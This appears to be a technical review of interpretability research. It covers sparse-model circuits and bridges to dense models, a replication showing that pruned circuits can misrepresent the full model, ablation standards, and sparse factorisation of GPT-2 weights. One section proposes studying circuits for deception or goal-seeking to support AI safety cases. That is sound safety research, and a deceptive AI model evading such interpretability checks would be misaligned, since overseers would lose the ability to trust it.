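Superposition adds another difference, because the interference it causes is part of what the dense model computes and a clean sparse circuit would omit that part. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives some idea of how much would be lost. It rewrites the 2.9 million weights of a one-layer model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the losses here), but tens of millions of helpful connections remained,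 far too many for anyone to read.

The researchers suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser description. Bridge training is in effect a search for such features, since the sparse model's channels can take on whatever meanings allow it to compute with few weights. The translation errors would show how well the search succeeds, but OpenAI has not published them.

### Mistakes that sparse and dense models share

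Gao and colleagues also have indirect evidence from comparing sparse and dense models without bridges. The models' losses on individual tokens are correlated, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of a token's difficulty comes from the text itself. For example, any model will predict poorly the name a programmer gives a new function, and any decent model will predict the colon after `else`. Two dense models correlate about as strongly, but that doesn't settle much, since they may not share circuits either. A sharper test would subtract each token's average difficulty across many models, then check whether sparse and dense models still make the same errors.

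The failure on long lists, which sparse and dense models share, is better evidence because the researchers predicted it from the bracket-counting circuit. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.01 over 200. A later head compares this average with a threshold to decide whether the list is nested. In a long enough nested list, the average falls below the threshold, and the model closes one bracket when it needs to close two.

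Small models could fail on long lists for other reasons, though, such as difficulty attending to a distant bracket. In a more specific test on the sparse model, the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model close the list as if it were nested. For dense models, they report only the long-list test. If the comment caused the same error in dense models, it would be harder to explain without some kind of averaging.

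### Does pruning find the sparse model's own circuit?

Jacob Drori's February 2026 replication concerns the other requirement, that the circuit describe the sparse model. Drori trained small sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as OpenAI had found. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked readable, but Drori found several ways in which they did not match what the full models were doing.

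In the original task, the model reads a name and an action and must continue with "he" or "she". Drori made a nonsense version in which the required answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model never learned.

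Pruning changed the roles of some components. One node responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the full one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends strongly to the name attended evenly to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names, but it left out an important part of the original mechanism.

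**Poor generalisation.** Another task used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had different genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In many of those 77, the circuit gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of such prompts right, so it could not have been relying on the second name alone.

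Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a slight push towards the right answer can become decisive. When Drori held the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

These results don't show that OpenAI's Python circuits are wrong, because Drori ablated nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI used mean ablation. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have needed about 100 more nodes for pronoun matching. The results also come from small models of simple stories, and they are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training.

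Researchers can also read sparse weights without pruning, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did. But their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and none tracks a state such as being inside an open string.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They compare it with causal scrubbing, a stricter standard with two parts:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance.
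- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, it should be possible to replace its value with any value the node takes on ordinary text, not just the average.

Their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and they found the second part alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for nodes that work, so it can find the rare sets where unnatural activations help. This happened with zero ablation in Drori's nonsense circuit. Repeating the test on OpenAI's models with mean ablation would show whether they have the same problem.

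OpenAI's reverse test, which removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model, does not rule this out. The test shows that the chosen nodes matter, but a circuit that omitted the queries and keys could still pass it.

One remedy, proposed in research on splitting a model's weights into simpler components, is to vary which omitted nodes are ablated. Suppose a behaviour requires a score above 3, and three nodes contribute 1, 4 and −4. The full model scores 1, so it does not have the behaviour. But ablating the third node to zero raises the score to 5, and pruning would report a two-node circuit for a behaviour the model lacks. If the search ablates the third node in only half its runs, the score is 5 in those runs and 1 in the others, so the false circuit fails half the time.

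A stricter version uses an adversary to find the combination of omitted nodes that does the most damage. The adversary needs restrictions, such as having to choose one combination for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual prompts and break even a correct circuit.

Bridge edits depend less on pruning, because it only helps the researchers choose a channel. But presenting the whole circuit as the dense model's mechanism requires the circuit to be faithful.

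### Bridges outside OpenAI

Drori reports no results from the replication's bridge-training code. The two-layer model by asher577 has bridges to one of Drori's dense models, but its page has no test results either. No later bridge tests appear to have come out by early December 2026, so OpenAI's two edits are still the only direct evidence.

The two-layer model would be convenient for further tests. It has four sublayers, so there are only 16 ways to mix the sparse and dense models, and eight of those switch between them more than once. A researcher could run all 16 to see whether the errors grow with each switch, which training on single switches doesn't show. Comparing bridge edits with edits in random directions would also take little compute in this model.

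### Two proposals for larger models

Gao and colleagues expect it to be infeasible to explain a frontier model completely with their method, mainly because sparse models need so much compute. They make two less ambitious proposals.

One option is to train a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The sparse model would have less to learn, and its circuits might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But the researchers would have to decide in advance which text counts as deception, and if their examples were too narrow, the circuits might not generalise. Drori's pronoun circuits fitted the prompts used for pruning but failed on a close variant that the full model could handle. The examples would most easily leave out rare or unfamiliar forms of deception, which are arguably the most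 important to catch.

Deception and refusal are also much less clearly defined than the published tasks, which each require a choice between two tokens. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, perhaps too large for people to interpret without help from AI. They also say that some abilities may have no simple description.

The other proposal is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. Researchers would look for circuit patterns that recur in these models, then for the same patterns in frontier models. Bridges to dense models could help researchers study superposition and interference.

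This would need a large increase in scale. OpenAI has struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, over a thousand times as many. A newer model could probably match GPT-3 with fewer weights, but the gap would still be wide. The plan also assumes that sparse and dense models of different sizes learn the same patterns. The authors call this plausible, and their preliminary evidence is the correlation between token losses, which has the weakness described above. OpenAI also cautions that the findings do not guarantee the approach will extend to more capable systems.

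### Factorising the dense model's own weights

Another approach avoids training a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

They choose A and B to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², where h is an activation vector that the dense model feeds into W on sample text. They cap the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. The method improves A and B in turn, keeping only the largest entries each time.

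Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has only 20 nonzero entries but connects 100 input-output pairs, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one. To find a circuit, the researchers rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and fix the others at their average values.

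The first tests replaced one MLP matrix at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the method needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low error, while the main alternatives needed about a million. At the same loss, its circuits also used fewer connections than those from transcoders. The results were similar in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more connections, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix into units.

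Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder because the errors accumulated across layers. Yan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the nonzero entries, and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. All three versions below have about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices:

| Version | Tokens used | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
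| Factorised, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from scratch | 2.88 billion | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned version matched the sparse model with less than 1% of the training text. Their circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the factorised model's circuit hurt performance, but removing the sparse model's circuit barely did. This is a weak test of OpenAI's approach at its sparsest, because the comparison model kept about a third of its weights rather than 1 in 1,000 and was trained without the limits on activations.

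Factorisation also introduces approximation errors. When the researchers allowed A and B a quarter as many nonzero entries as one GPT-2 matrix, the product differed from the original by about 41% of the matrix's overall size. A version fitted to the weights alone reduced the difference to 37%, but predicted text less well at high sparsity. Even a good average match on text does not guarantee the same output on every input. Fine-tuning rewarded correct predictions of the text rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the loss could improve while the computation moved further from the original. Bridge training at least includes terms that compare the hybrid passes with the dense model's predictions.

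Factorisation works inside a sublayer, where bridges don't determine the mechanism, and it keeps the dense model's own residual stream. But its units still read and write the dense model's neurons and channels, most of which have several meanings, and a short list of connections is less useful if nobody can say what they connect. Bridges offer channels that are easier to interpret, but they require training another model and showing that it works like the original.

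Yan and colleagues also note that their factors are not unique, so different settings or sample text could produce different units and circuits. They replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-2 Small is the largest model in which they replaced all the matrices.
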